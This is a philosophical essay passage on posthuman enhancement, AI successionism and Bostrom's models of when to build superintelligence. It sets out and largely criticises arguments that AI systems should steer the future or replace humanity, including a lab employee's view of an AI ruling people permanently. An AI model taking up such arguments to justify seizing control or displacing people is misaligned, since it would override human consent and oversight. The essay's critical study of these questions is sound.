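His argument better supports a more limited policy of doing research until a disconnection is close. He says people must put themselves in a position to recognize technologies that could cause a disconnection, and that the evidence will appear when one is close. Going past that point would need a separate argument, and by then there would be some evidence to base it on.

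### Agar's appeal to human values

Another response to the impasse is to deny that humans need posthuman values at all. The philosopher Nicholas Agar holds that humans should judge enhancement by human standards, a view that Blackford (2021) sets out and criticizes in *Destiny and Desire*. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or near the current human range. He rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond that range, for example by making people much cleverer than Einstein or letting them live much longer than Jeanne Calment, who reached 122.

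Agar defends what he calls species relativism, the view that experiences members of one species are right to value may have no value for members of another. A posthuman might be right to love posthuman life even though a human is right to want none of it. If Agar is correct, humans can assign posthuman life a value in an expected-value calculation, and they should do so by human standards. He thinks that the value is low for radical enhancement, because people would lose much of what they now care about.

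Blackford agrees with Agar that values have no authority over us independent of what we care about. He also thinks people can only choose by the values they have. But he doubts there is a single set of human values rich enough for Agar's purpose. Nearly all societies value survival, security and care for children, but beyond these people disagree deeply. Blackford suggests that Agar would have a stronger argument if he appealed to whatever values he happens to share with his readers.

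People can also value human things without valuing staying human. People in many societies resent ageing and the limits of their own minds, and may want to escape them. Some also value being open to change, including change in their own values. If so, human standards could favour radical enhancement, and Agar would have to show that they don't.

Blackford also questions whether radical enhancement would make people nonhuman in Agar's sense. Agar defines a species as a population whose members can breed with one another and not with outsiders, and he expects enhanced people to become reproductively separate. Blackford replies that ageless people might mostly marry each other, as rich people in Hollywood do, and still have children with other people. Roden objects that Agar's definition doesn't apply to beings that don't reproduce sexually.

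The debate about very long lives shows how hard it is to apply human standards to a life that no human has lived. Bernard Williams argued that immortality would become unbearably boring. Agar is sceptical about boredom but predicts that people who didn't age would be terrified of accidents, and he cites the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey's admitted fear of driving. Blackford suspects that de Grey's fear is a personal quirk, and reports that Martha Nussbaum similarly suspects Williams's fear of boredom reflected his temperament. These philosophers are all human and largely share a culture, but they disagree about whether the outcome would be dull, frightening or wonderful.

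### Unequal moral risks

The philosopher John Danaher reconstructs Agar's case as an argument about moral uncertainty. Its conclusion, like that of the argument about Harry's dinner, is that the chooser should avoid an option that may be seriously wrong and would bring little benefit if it weren't.

Agar distinguishes the external goods that an ability produces from the internal goods of using it. A calculator gives the right answer, which is an external good, but its user misses the internal good of understanding the problem. Radical enhancement might take away most of the internal goods people now have. The loss would be terrible if nothing could replace them, but posthuman life might contain new internal goods, possibly better ones. Agar argues that even then people would gain little that they needed, because machines can supply the external goods. A pharaoh who wants a pyramid can buy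 hauling equipment instead of giving his workers robotic limbs. Refusing enhancement therefore looks safer whether or not new internal goods would replace the old ones.

Danaher rejects the argument he has reconstructed, because it assumes that refusing radical enhancement is nearly free of risk. Machines that produce the external goods often take over the work that gave people the internal ones. A surgeon replaced by a robot can no longer use her skill, whatever happens to the patients. Enhancement might let people keep up with the machines and so preserve goods that Agar wants to protect. Danaher also cites Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu's argument that humans need moral enhancement to survive dangers such as climate change and weapons of mass destruction. He concludes that uncertainty doesn't decisively favour either side.

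Whether enhancement is the better choice can depend on the value of refusing it. Suppose, using made-up figures, that enhancement is worth −100 if the old goods are irreplaceable and +20 if they aren't, with equal chances. Its expected value is then −40. If refusing leaves everything as it is, refusing is worth 0 and is the better choice. If refusing means that machines gradually displace people, at a loss of 50 on either view, enhancement is better by 10. The table for creating posthumans needs the same correction, because it gave creating nothing a value of 0. If no one creates posthumans, the world will still change in other ways, some of which may also be hard to evaluate.

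### Posthuman lives that humans could recognize as good

So far the value of a posthuman life has been either unknown or low. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argued that some posthuman lives would be extremely good, and that it could be good for most people now alive to become posthuman. He defined a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity (staying healthy, thinking, or feeling) far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology.

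Much of his argument relies on people who already have more of a capacity than most. If very talented musicians work at least as hard to improve as beginners do, then the benefits of musical ability don't seem to run out near the top of the human range, and it would be odd if they stopped exactly where the range does. He also argues that the very old can judge better than the young whether another year at their age is worth living. In one study he cites, researchers asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 whether they would accept a shorter life in excellent health. About 41% wouldn't give up any time.

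Bostrom's other argument is about our ignorance of posthuman lives. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a deep valley, until one day a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea. The tribe could reasonably suppose that such a large area contains great riches. The range of lives open to posthumans is likewise far larger than the range open to humans, so Bostrom thinks it would be surprising if the best lives were all in the human part. A child can't understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, and we may be in the same position with emotions that our brains can't yet produce.

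Both arguments reasonably support the claim that *some* posthuman lives would be very good. They don't support making posthumans without knowing which kind will result. A larger territory probably contains worse places as well as better ones, and Bostrom agrees that some posthuman lives would be wretched. If one kind of posthuman life in a hundred were worth +1,000 and the others −20, a random pick would be worth −9.8 on average. Bostrom also sets aside cost, risk and social consequences, and stipulates a society that suits its posthuman members about as well as ours suits us. Members of the tribe who don't like the plains can presumably walk home, but making posthumans may not be reversible.

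Bostrom's posthumans are also easier to evaluate than Roden's, because he defines them by capacities that humans already value. His extended example is a person of 170 who invents new art forms, plays games that ordinary humans couldn't follow, and still helps friends in trouble. We can approve of this life because it closely resembles a good human life. He admits that our imagination fails for lives less like ours, and he leaves open whether every pair of lives can be compared. In *Posthuman Life*, Roden complains that people on both sides of the enhancement debate project a human face onto an empty screen. Bostrom's example fits the complaint, although people could deliberately try to create posthumans who resemble us.

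Bostrom mentions the theory that something is valuable for a person if she would value it when perfectly rational, informed and acquainted with it. The theory offers a standard for judging lives that nobody has tried. But acquaintance with posthuman life might make people approve of it whether or not it was good, just as the vampire's bite might make them approve of being vampires. Bostrom doesn't rest his case on the theory, and he allows that better acquaintance might turn people against posthuman life.

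Bostrom does have a good answer to the objection that posthuman life could be good only for posthumans. According to this objection, a clover wouldn't benefit from becoming a rhododendron, because each plant does well by thriving as the kind of plant it is. Bostrom replies that a person, unlike a plant, has interests that depend on what she cares about, and she can care about becoming something else. He adds that the change could be gradual, and that she could choose each step while keeping her memories, her friends and many of her old desires. A child who grows up goes through a transformation at least as great, and nobody thinks the child would be better off staying a child.

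### Small steps

Children, however, grow up among adults, who can show them roughly what to expect. Blackford thinks this is the main difference between radical enhancement and ordinary life-changing choices. People become parents, doctors or soldiers without knowing exactly how it will change them, but they have seen others do it, whereas nobody has yet been radically enhanced. Using Callard's distinction, he says the first people to try it would be having an adventure, since they couldn't aspire to a way of life that nobody had lived.

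He therefore recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, with regular pauses to assess the results and decide whether to continue. At each stage, people should limit how bad the worst result could be, judged by their current values. They should also avoid changes that would weaken people's sympathy for one another, because a society divided between humans and posthumans who felt nothing for each other might end in violence. People can check these things without evaluating posthuman life as a whole.

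A small trial can be valuable even if nobody can reverse it. Take the earlier case, in which the full change is worth +100 or −100 with equal chances. Suppose people first try it at one hundredth of the scale. If the trial goes well, they complete the change and get +100. If it goes badly, they stop at −1. The expected value is 49.5, compared with 0 for making the full change at once. This assumes that the trial stays small and that its result predicts the result at full scale. The first assumption would fail if the trial produced beings who could multiply without human help. The second could fail if we could learn little from one ageless person among mortals about a society in which nobody aged.

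Taking small steps also doesn't settle whose values should count. Suppose a society takes ten steps, and at each pause people judge the next one to be worth +1 by the values they then hold. By the first generation's values, each step is worth −3. People therefore approve every step, for a total of +10, while the first generation would have put the total at −30. Blackford wouldn't necessarily object. He points out that people have abandoned many sexual taboos and many old reasons for going to war, and that their ancestors might have prevented these changes if they had foreseen them. But a society that had gradually become terrible might be just as satisfied with its own changes.

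A review could partly guard against this by asking whether people now approve of the next step and whether the people who began the process would have approved once they understood it. When the answers differ, the society at least knows that it is relying on its new values. The society also has to keep the power to stop. Roden defines posthumans as beings that can manage without the rest of us, so humans would have to hold their last effective review before any existed.

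## AI as successor: the appeal to values we cannot grasp

AI successionists think that artificial intelligence should eventually take humanity's place. Roden wanted people to make posthumans in order to judge them, but successionists believe we already have reason to expect that the right machines would be worth more than we are. Their main argument is that a greater mind may find values as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a fish's.

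*Alignment and succession* distinguishes two forms of successionism, a name it credits to Andrew Critch. Control successionism holds that AIs should steer the future instead of humans. Experiential successionism holds that a universe in which only AIs have experiences could be good, perhaps better than any human future. Someone who wants an incorruptible AI government for human citizens accepts a mild form of control successionism but can still reject experiential successionism.

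*The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Sigal Samuel, Vox, 2026) describes a symposium for people who take both claims seriously. Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm, organised it at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

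### What makes a successor worthy

Faggella set out his criteria in an essay called *A Worthy Successor*. Sutner and Ajao, who interviewed him for the publisher TechTarget, quote his definition of a worthy successor as one that would surpass the whole human species in "capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" seems to make moral value follow from the other three traits, so engineers might not need a separate test for it. They have no such test, though they could at least try to test whether a machine solves harder problems than people do or survives disasters that would kill humans.

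At the symposium, he gave more weight to consciousness. He suggested that the "flame of consciousness", meaning the ability to have experiences and to matter morally, may be the rarest and most precious thing in existence. Humanity carries the flame for now. He asked why we shouldn't let AI carry it if AI could take it much further and create kinds of bliss and value that humans could never dream of.

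Faggella also uses the word "potentia" for what a successor should carry forward. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a former successionist, takes it to mean roughly "the spark of life". A commenter on *Alignment and succession* offers a gentler reading, in which life grows more complex while human individuality is respected. On this reading, the idea of a worthy successor involves questioning whether humans need to be in charge but doesn't presuppose that AIs will replace them.

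Faggella doesn't welcome every replacement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites him as a successionist who opposes tormenting or destroying people, though his position still allows AIs to replace them. In *AI After Us*, Wright (2026) discussed with him which kinds of succession to avoid. Faggella also expects humanity to "fade out" fairly soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, whatever people want. He told Sutner and Ajao that people won't have much control over this, but could perhaps arrange a nice way of bowing out.

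If he is right about that, the case for a worthy successor is much easier to make, because the alternative is a worse successor or none. Even *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that people should try to build a good successor if human extinction is nearly inevitable. The dispute is about whether to choose a successor when humanity could survive.

Other advocates want different things from a successor. In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an interview with Faggella, the cosmologist Martin Rees requires it to be conscious. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, trusts the universe's tendency towards more intelligent systems and has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he could accept human extinction because AIs learn from human writing, so the human spirit would in some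 sense live on. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, someone defending a handover to AI wanted the machines to be smart and virtuous. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, also an interview with Faggella, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a whole civilization as the successor.

Many people who hope for posthumans reject AI successionism. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that they want to become the posthumans themselves, for example by uploading their minds. Torres thinks the label hides how many people outside the successionist camp would also accept the end of the human species.

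### The argument as expected value

The argument from ungraspable value has three steps. Earlier forms of life could not have understood what humans value, such as music, justice or mathematics. A greater intelligence may discover values that we cannot understand either. Those values could be so much greater than ours that even a small chance of realizing them outweighs what humans would lose.

Suppose that keeping humanity is worth 0 and that replacing it costs 1,000 in human losses. If a successor has a probability p of finding some ungraspable value V, the advocate should favour replacement when

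pV > 1,000.

At a probability of one in a thousand, V has to be above a million. The advocate can ask how anyone knows it isn't, given how much more there is in a human life than in a fish's. If a sceptic cuts the probability to one in ten thousand, the threshold rises to ten million, and the advocate can ask the same question again. Evidence about the probability could defeat the argument only by reducing the probability to zero, because the advocate never has to say how large V is.

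But a mind with capacities beyond ours might also suffer in ways we can't imagine, or do wrongs for which we have no concept. If D is the size of that disvalue and q its probability, the expected value of replacement is

pV − qD − 1,000.

D is no more bounded than V. If both are two million and both have a probability of one in a thousand, they cancel, leaving only the human losses. If the ungraspable disvalue is twice as likely as the value, the total is 2,000 − 4,000 − 1,000 = −3,000. As the earlier cases of cluelessness showed, ignorance alone doesn't establish that the two are balanced, but it doesn't favour value over disvalue either. The advocate therefore needs some other reason to expect more unknown value than unknown disvalue, and the usual one is the history of life.

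### From past growth to future growth

Shapiro illustrates this history with Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which divides life into three stages. Genes almost entirely fix what simple organisms do, humans can learn and pass on ideas, and a machine could redesign both its software and its hardware. Shapiro finds this hard to dispute as a description of the physical world, since humans are made of ordinary matter and nothing in science guarantees they will always be superior to machines. But Tegmark defines the stages by how much a form of life can change itself, and a being that can change anything about itself could change for the worse.

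The claim that value grew over this history depends on humans judging that human life is better than what came before. Suppose evolution had instead produced intelligent creatures who cared only about building perfectly regular hives. They would look back at ancestors who couldn't appreciate a hive and conclude that value had grown enormously. Almost any lineage intelligent enough to ask the question would judge itself favorably, so that judgment is weak evidence, for the same reason that unanimous praise from vampires is weak evidence.

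The advocate can answer that humans kept what earlier animals had and added to it. We still enjoy food, warmth and company, and we also have music, so we aren't simply praising whatever we happen to be. This is a good reply, but it limits the inference to successors that keep what humans value and add to it. A machine that discovered something new but couldn't love anyone would lack something humans value, and we can't infer from the move from fish to humans whether the gain would be worth the loss.

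The same growth in intelligence also produced torture, factory farms and the ability to fear death years in advance. If we extend the trend, we should expect greater extremes of both good and bad. The trend may not apply to machines, because in our ancestors intelligence developed along with feeling and social life. If the value of human life depends mostly on feeling, a machine with only intelligence would not continue the trend.

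Earlier growth did not require replacement either, since bacteria and fish are still here. *Why I am not a successionist* also distinguishes having descendants from being displaced. Chimp-like ancestors had humans as descendants. Its example of displacement is a scenario in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become highly intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. Even if the llamas' world were better, the chimps would have had reason to object to the end of their own line.

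Another argument for the inference is that moral truths exist and smarter minds will find them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) replies that the arguments for such truths aren't decisive enough to stake humanity's future on. Even if moral truths exist, people disagree about what they are, so nobody can say how an AI that discovered them would behave. An AI that concluded utilitarianism is correct might want humans to be happy, or it might replace them because machines could produce pleasure with less space and energy.

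An AI could discover new values without replacing humans. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) examines Bostrom's argument that powerful agents elsewhere in the cosmos may share norms that a superintelligence could discover. On that argument, the superintelligence could help humans comply with the norms. People often follow expert advice that they don't fully understand, so they might be able to comply even without understanding the norms. An advocate of succession would have to show that the new values can exist only if humans give up their place.

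Buhler (2023) argues in *Predicting what future people value* that people can study how values are likely to develop, partly from how they changed in the past. If he is right, a successor's values may be less mysterious than the argument assumes. But predicting that a successor will value something doesn't show that it is valuable. Even if we predicted the hive-builders' tastes perfectly, we could still see no reason to let them replace us.

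### Two unknown successors

Suppose engineers have enough resources to build only one of two successors, Aster or Birch. Both would be far more intelligent than humans, and we know equally little about what each would come to value.

The appeal to ungraspable value can't help anyone choose between Aster and Birch, because it supports both equally, and the possibility of ungraspable disvalue counts equally against both. It also gives Aster, once in power, a reason to step aside for a still greater mind whose values Aster can't grasp. If every successor accepted the argument, each would give up its own values for ones it couldn't understand, and none would remain in power to enjoy what it had found.

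To choose between Aster and Birch, the advocate has to know some difference between them. Suppose Aster has a 90% chance of being conscious, Birch has a 10% chance, and the advocate values a conscious successor at 500. Let u be the total value of the ungraspable outcomes, good and bad, weighted by their probabilities.

| | Value by present standards | Ungraspable part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster | 0.9 × 500 = 450 | u | 450 + u |
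| Birch | 0.1 × 500 = 50 | u | 50 + u |

Aster is better by 400 whatever u is. If the advocate cares about creativity instead, and puts Aster at 100 and Birch at 300, Birch is better by 200. In both cases, the choice depends on a value that people hold now. Actual successionists also differ on this test. Aster would be the better choice under Rees's condition, while Birch might be better under Faggella's written definition if it were more capable and more likely to survive.

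The ungraspable part still seems to matter when we compare either successor with humanity. If human losses are 1,000, Aster is worth building when u is above 550, and Birch when u is above 950, so both are worth building if u is 2,000. Someone who relies on ungraspable value to justify Aster should therefore also let Birch replace humanity if Aster isn't available, even though Birch is probably not conscious. Rees presumably wouldn't accept this, and it would be odd for someone who wants to preserve consciousness to do so. Their case for Aster must rest more on consciousness than on the unknown values.

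They could reply that the two can't be separated, because ungraspable values may need a conscious mind to experience them. Let w be the expected worth of those experiences if the successor is conscious. Aster's total is then 450 + 0.9w and Birch's is 50 + 0.1w, so Aster is ahead by 400 + 0.8w. The unknown experiences now affect the choice, and could easily outweigh the 400. But Aster is better only if w is above −500, and a conscious successor could also suffer unimaginably. The claim that its experiences would be good on balance has to rest on what we know about conscious minds and what we now think is good for them.

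This reply is the best version of the argument, since people can reasonably treat consciousness as a clue to goods they only partly understand. Callard's aspiring wine lover does something similar. But the advocate then relies on a standard that critics can understand and dispute, and can't dismiss their objections merely by saying that the successor's values would be beyond their understanding.

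The imagined improvements that make succession attractive also tend to appeal to present tastes. *Alignment and succession* compares a successionist to someone who wants to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones because these would provide more of the greenness and birdsong that people say they like. The worry is that nobody can list everything that makes a forest good, so a machine that maximized the listed features would lose the rest. A commenter objected that plastic was a poor example of an improvement, and described a forest with redwood-sized trees that grow peaches and walnuts, mushrooms that light the paths at night, and no biting insects. That forest sounds better only because people already like peaches and dislike being bitten.

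If the advocate relies on familiar values, the case for succession is an ordinary argument that a vast number of happy digital minds would be better than a smaller number of humans. *Eigenism* (2026) rejects this argument on equally familiar grounds. It holds that minds matter most to a community when they bring something irreplaceable, so mass-producing copies adds little. It also holds that wellbeing has moral weight only when it is connected to the lives of others. Many utilitarians would disagree, since a copy's pain seems to hurt as much as an original's. Both sides can argue about this without appealing to values beyond human understanding.

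### Living people and their consent

The figure of 1,000 for human losses obscures the fact that billions of people want to go on living, and that many of them want children and grandchildren. Samuel objects that value is always value *to someone*, and that "we're valuable to us". This implies that a successor's happiness would not compensate the people who made way for it. It doesn't show that the successor's happiness wouldn't count, because a conscious successor would be someone too.

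Successionists can reply that nobody has to die early. In another comment on *Alignment and succession*, people come to know an AI so compassionate, intelligent and poetic that they would rather it continue as their descendant than have children. The commenter asks why someone who expects to hold this view in fifty years, correctly and without having been tricked or addicted, shouldn't adopt it now.

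Someone who was certain that she would correctly come to this view should accept it now. But a person who thinks there is a 30% chance of that has reason to be only about 30% confident in the view today, and waiting would let her find out. It is also hard to check that she wasn't tricked into the view. *Alignment and succession* notes that enough fentanyl could make a person keep choosing fentanyl, which is no reason to start taking it. Even if some people freely chose AI heirs, their choice wouldn't bind neighbours who wanted children.

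Consent would be a problem even if a successor treated everyone well. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he thought this one much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even such optimistic visions leave little room for people to determine their own future.

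One of the commenters on *Alignment and succession* answers that people already give up power when they join a democracy or a market, and gain other freedoms in return. That is true, but voters can remove a government at the next election. People who handed the future to a successor permanently could not take it back, and anyone who objected from the start would have had no say unless asked. The guests at Faggella's symposium could consent only for themselves.

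### The charge of species prejudice

In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing that digital minds should take over. The charge is that preferring humans merely because they are human resembles preferring people of one's own race. Faggella made a similar point at the symposium when he asked whether we should tie our moral aspirations forever to 23 chromosomes.

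The charge has some force against anyone who would ignore a conscious machine's pain because of what the machine is made of. But it supports giving similar interests similar weight, not letting one being replace another. A hospital that treats patients of all races equally doesn't kill one patient to make room for another who would enjoy life more.

We can check whether an objection depends on species by reversing the roles. Suppose conscious AIs already live on a planet, and someone proposes to replace them with biological creatures who might discover greater values. The AIs could object that they want to continue existing and that nobody asked for their consent. Their objections would be as good as ours, so the objections from interests and consent aren't prejudice in favour of humans.

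Arguments from loyalty to one's own kind are more open to objection. *Alignment and succession* defends a degree of "territoriality", in which people may protect their place in the world without first proving that they are its best possible occupants. A critic in the comments calls this self-defeating, because AI companies could refuse to give up their projects on the same grounds, and AIs could claim the whole universe. Another commenter says he feels no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of posthuman AIs, because he expects neither to share his values.

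The critic is right that loyalty can't settle a conflict between two groups that both have it. But that doesn't oblige either group to surrender, and loyalty is compatible with rules against taking what others already have. The comment about distant descendants shows that not everyone feels this loyalty. Those who do may still act on it, just as parents may save for their own child without claiming that the child is worth more than others.

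Samuel defends humanity without trying to preserve it unchanged. Pope Leo wrote in a recent encyclical that people must "remain profoundly human", but Samuel finds this insufficient because humans have never been a fixed category. Farming changed our jaws, and algorithms are now changing our attention. A humanist who shares her view can accept large changes to human beings and still object to replacing them.

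### Many successors instead of one

In *Blooming the Space of Intelligence and Value*, Faggella interviewed Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Mimir Center for Long-Term Futures Research. The title suggests a more pluralist picture, with a growing variety of minds and values instead of a single heir. Similarly, the commenter who designed the better forest would be elated if it existed somewhere, but he wouldn't want it to replace every forest on Earth.

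Variety avoids the choice between Aster and Birch, but it doesn't automatically raise the expected value. Suppose one of them would be worth 100 with all the available resources, the other would be worth nothing, and nobody knows which is which. Picking one at random has an expected value of 50. If value rises in proportion to resources, giving each half is also worth 50.

Sharing resources between the two successors does better if the first resources each one receives add the most value. If half the resources can produce 80 of the possible 100, sharing is worth 80. Sharing also does better if people can compare the results and later give the better successor a larger share. And if humans keep a share, people who dislike both successors don't have to lose everything.

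Pluralists still have to decide which minds to exclude. A world with every possible kind of mind would include some that lived in agony and some that enjoyed causing it, and excluding either kind means applying our current values. A pluralist world also lasts only if no member can seize what belongs to the others. Before admitting minds much more intelligent than ours, people would have to be confident that those minds could not do so.

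## When to build superintelligence: counting only what can be measured

Successionists rest much of their case on values that nobody can yet describe, but Nick Bostrom's case for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) relies on longer life and better health, which most people already want. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks which launch date would give people now alive the most expected quality-adjusted years of life. He doesn't count people who may be born later, and he sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as digital minds with moral status and infinite ethics.

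Bostrom compares humanity's choice about whether to build superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient can wait for a better surgeon, but might die in the meantime. Bostrom rejects other writers' comparison to Russian roulette because refusing to build superintelligence doesn't make anyone safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else will eventually die too.

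### Where the 97% figure comes from

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that constant risk, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

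If x is the probability that launching kills everyone at once, launching gives an expected 1,400 × (1 − x) years. This is more than 40 when

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.971.

Launching therefore raises life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe below about 97%. Even at a 90% risk, people could expect 140 years instead of 40.

The threshold rises to 98.6% if a year of life after the launch is twice as good as a year now. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold falls to 33.3%. So the 97% figure depends mainly on the assumption that superintelligence would stop people from ageing.

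The paper titles its table of these thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk", which invites a misreading. When a reader took the model as an endorsement of a 97% risk, Bostrom replied that it shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and isn't meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the benefits are distributed and whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth. The paper also denies that its analysis supports any particular policy.

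### How long to wait for safer technology

People could also launch later, after more safety research. In the second model, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if people launch today. Safety research cuts that risk by a fixed fraction g each year. If r = −ln(1 − g), the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), and the expected years of life for people now alive are

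E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that it goes well, and the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, p* is about 18.6%. At that level, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and about four-fifths of them would have gained a long life from an immediate launch, so the loss from waiting would equal the gain. The best delay is 8.1 months if the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

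In this model, faster safety research lowers p*, the highest risk at which launching is the best choice, but the risk also falls to p* sooner. If research halves the risk every year, someone who starts at 50% should wait 3.9 years and launch at about 3.4%. Slow research is often a reason to launch earlier. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, p* is 69%, so someone who starts at 50% should launch immediately.

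The recommended delays are longest when the starting risk is very high and research reduces it slowly. With progress of 1% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends waiting 35.5 years from a starting risk of 99%. Its table gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95%, but this appears to be a slip, since the paper's formula gives 31.4. If the risk is 99% and research never reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

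One reader worried that people would repeat the calculation every year and keep postponing the launch. They wouldn't if they followed this formula, because p* stays the same while the risk keeps falling. Bostrom has a related worry about politics. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each new group of leaders will have a personal interest in waiting and may put off the launch again.

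### Discounting, quality and diminishing returns

The next three models change how much the years count. The delays below are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and apply if research cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Model | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
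| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is, which greatly reduces the value of a very long life. At a 3% annual discount rate, an expected 40 years count as 18.2 and an expected 1,400 years as only 32.6. If people must choose between launching now and never launching, the highest risk at which launching is better falls from 97% to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44%. The paper doesn't report this figure, but it follows from the formulas and agrees with the tables, where launching is best at a 20% risk and never launching is best at 50% when there is no safety progress.

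The third row uses quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A QALY is a year of life multiplied by a weight for its quality, usually 1 for full health and 0 for death. Bostrom needs only the ratio between the quality of life before the launch and after it. Doubling the quality of later life shortens the wait, because each year of delay then loses more QALYs.

However, making life after the launch even better has a limited effect on when to launch. With discounting and 10% safety progress, someone who starts at a 50% risk of a failed launch should wait about 3.6 years even if life afterward would be infinitely good. The better that life would be, the more people lose through delay, but also through a failed launch. Some successionists cite enormous unknown values as a reason to hurry, but if those values are real and safety is improving, they are also a reason to protect the chance of reaching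 them.

The last row assumes that each additional year matters less than the one before. Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left, although their expected number of years is the same either way. Bostrom models this by raising total discounted QALYs to the power 0.74, in line with studies in health economics. If we apply the same exponent to the undiscounted figures in his first model, 1,400 years count about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. The threshold for launching falls from 97% to about 93%, so this degree of caution doesn't change the result much.

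### Hurrying first and pausing later

Researchers may make faster progress on safety once they have the system they are trying to make safe. Bostrom therefore divides the time before a launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI becomes available, and he assumes that safety improves moderately during it. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having AGI and deploying it widely. Researchers can test the real system during the pause and use it in their work, so he assumes rapid progress at first and then diminishing returns.

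*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers a scenario in which AGI is five years away and safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. During a pause at that point, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, then 5% and eventually 2%. If the risk today is 50%, the paper recommends a pause of 1.3 years, ending just as the rate falls to 5%.

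If people can also choose how quickly AGI arrives, the best policy in the same scenario is to get it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch five years earlier than in the first version. We calculate from his assumed rates that the risk at launch would be about 26%, compared with 20% if they let the five years pass.

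This advice rests on two uncertain assumptions: that having the real system would produce a burst of safety progress, which is plausible but unmeasured, and that developers who hurry to AGI will then be able to pause. Bostrom says it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is a few months. A developer that speeds up and then can't pause would launch earlier without the safety gains that were supposed to justify speeding up, and the risk in the example would still be 50%.

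The best length for the pause also depends on how many people die in the meantime. If medicine reduced the death rate to 1/1,400 before the launch, the best pause in this scenario would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If war or new weapons made the world more dangerous, more people would die while waiting, so the best pause would be shorter. At a starting risk of 20%, doubling the death rate shortens it from 9.4 to 3.6 months.

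In another version, people don't know how dangerous the system is. They start by treating seven levels of risk between 1% and 99% as equally likely, and they run tests during the pause. A system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing each test, so a single pass is weak evidence. People launch earlier if the tests go well and later if they don't. The tests raise expected utility in all eight of the paper's scenarios, by 0.06% to 3.58%. This benefit is a form of option value, and as Bostrom points out, it depends on decision-makers being willing to act on the results.

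### Priority to the worse off

An average for the whole population hides how far the interests of old and young people can diverge. Suppose research cuts a starting risk of 50% by 10% a year. For someone who expects to live another eight years, the undiscounted formula gives a p* of 54%, so this person should want to launch now. For someone who expects to live another 60 years, p* is 13% and the best delay is nearly 13 years. These figures are rough because the formula assumes a constant death rate.

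Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this weighting favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but this doesn't fully make up for their lower life expectancy.

The argument depends on whether people are badly off because they have few years left, which gives old people the stronger claim, or because they have lived for only a short time, which gives young people the stronger claim. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example of two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 without a drug that would let one of them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he thinks it implausible that the younger person has the stronger claim to it. He prefers to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, this probably favours an earlier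 launch, since young people can expect medical progress to give them longer lives than most old people will have had. He leaves the result for poor countries open.

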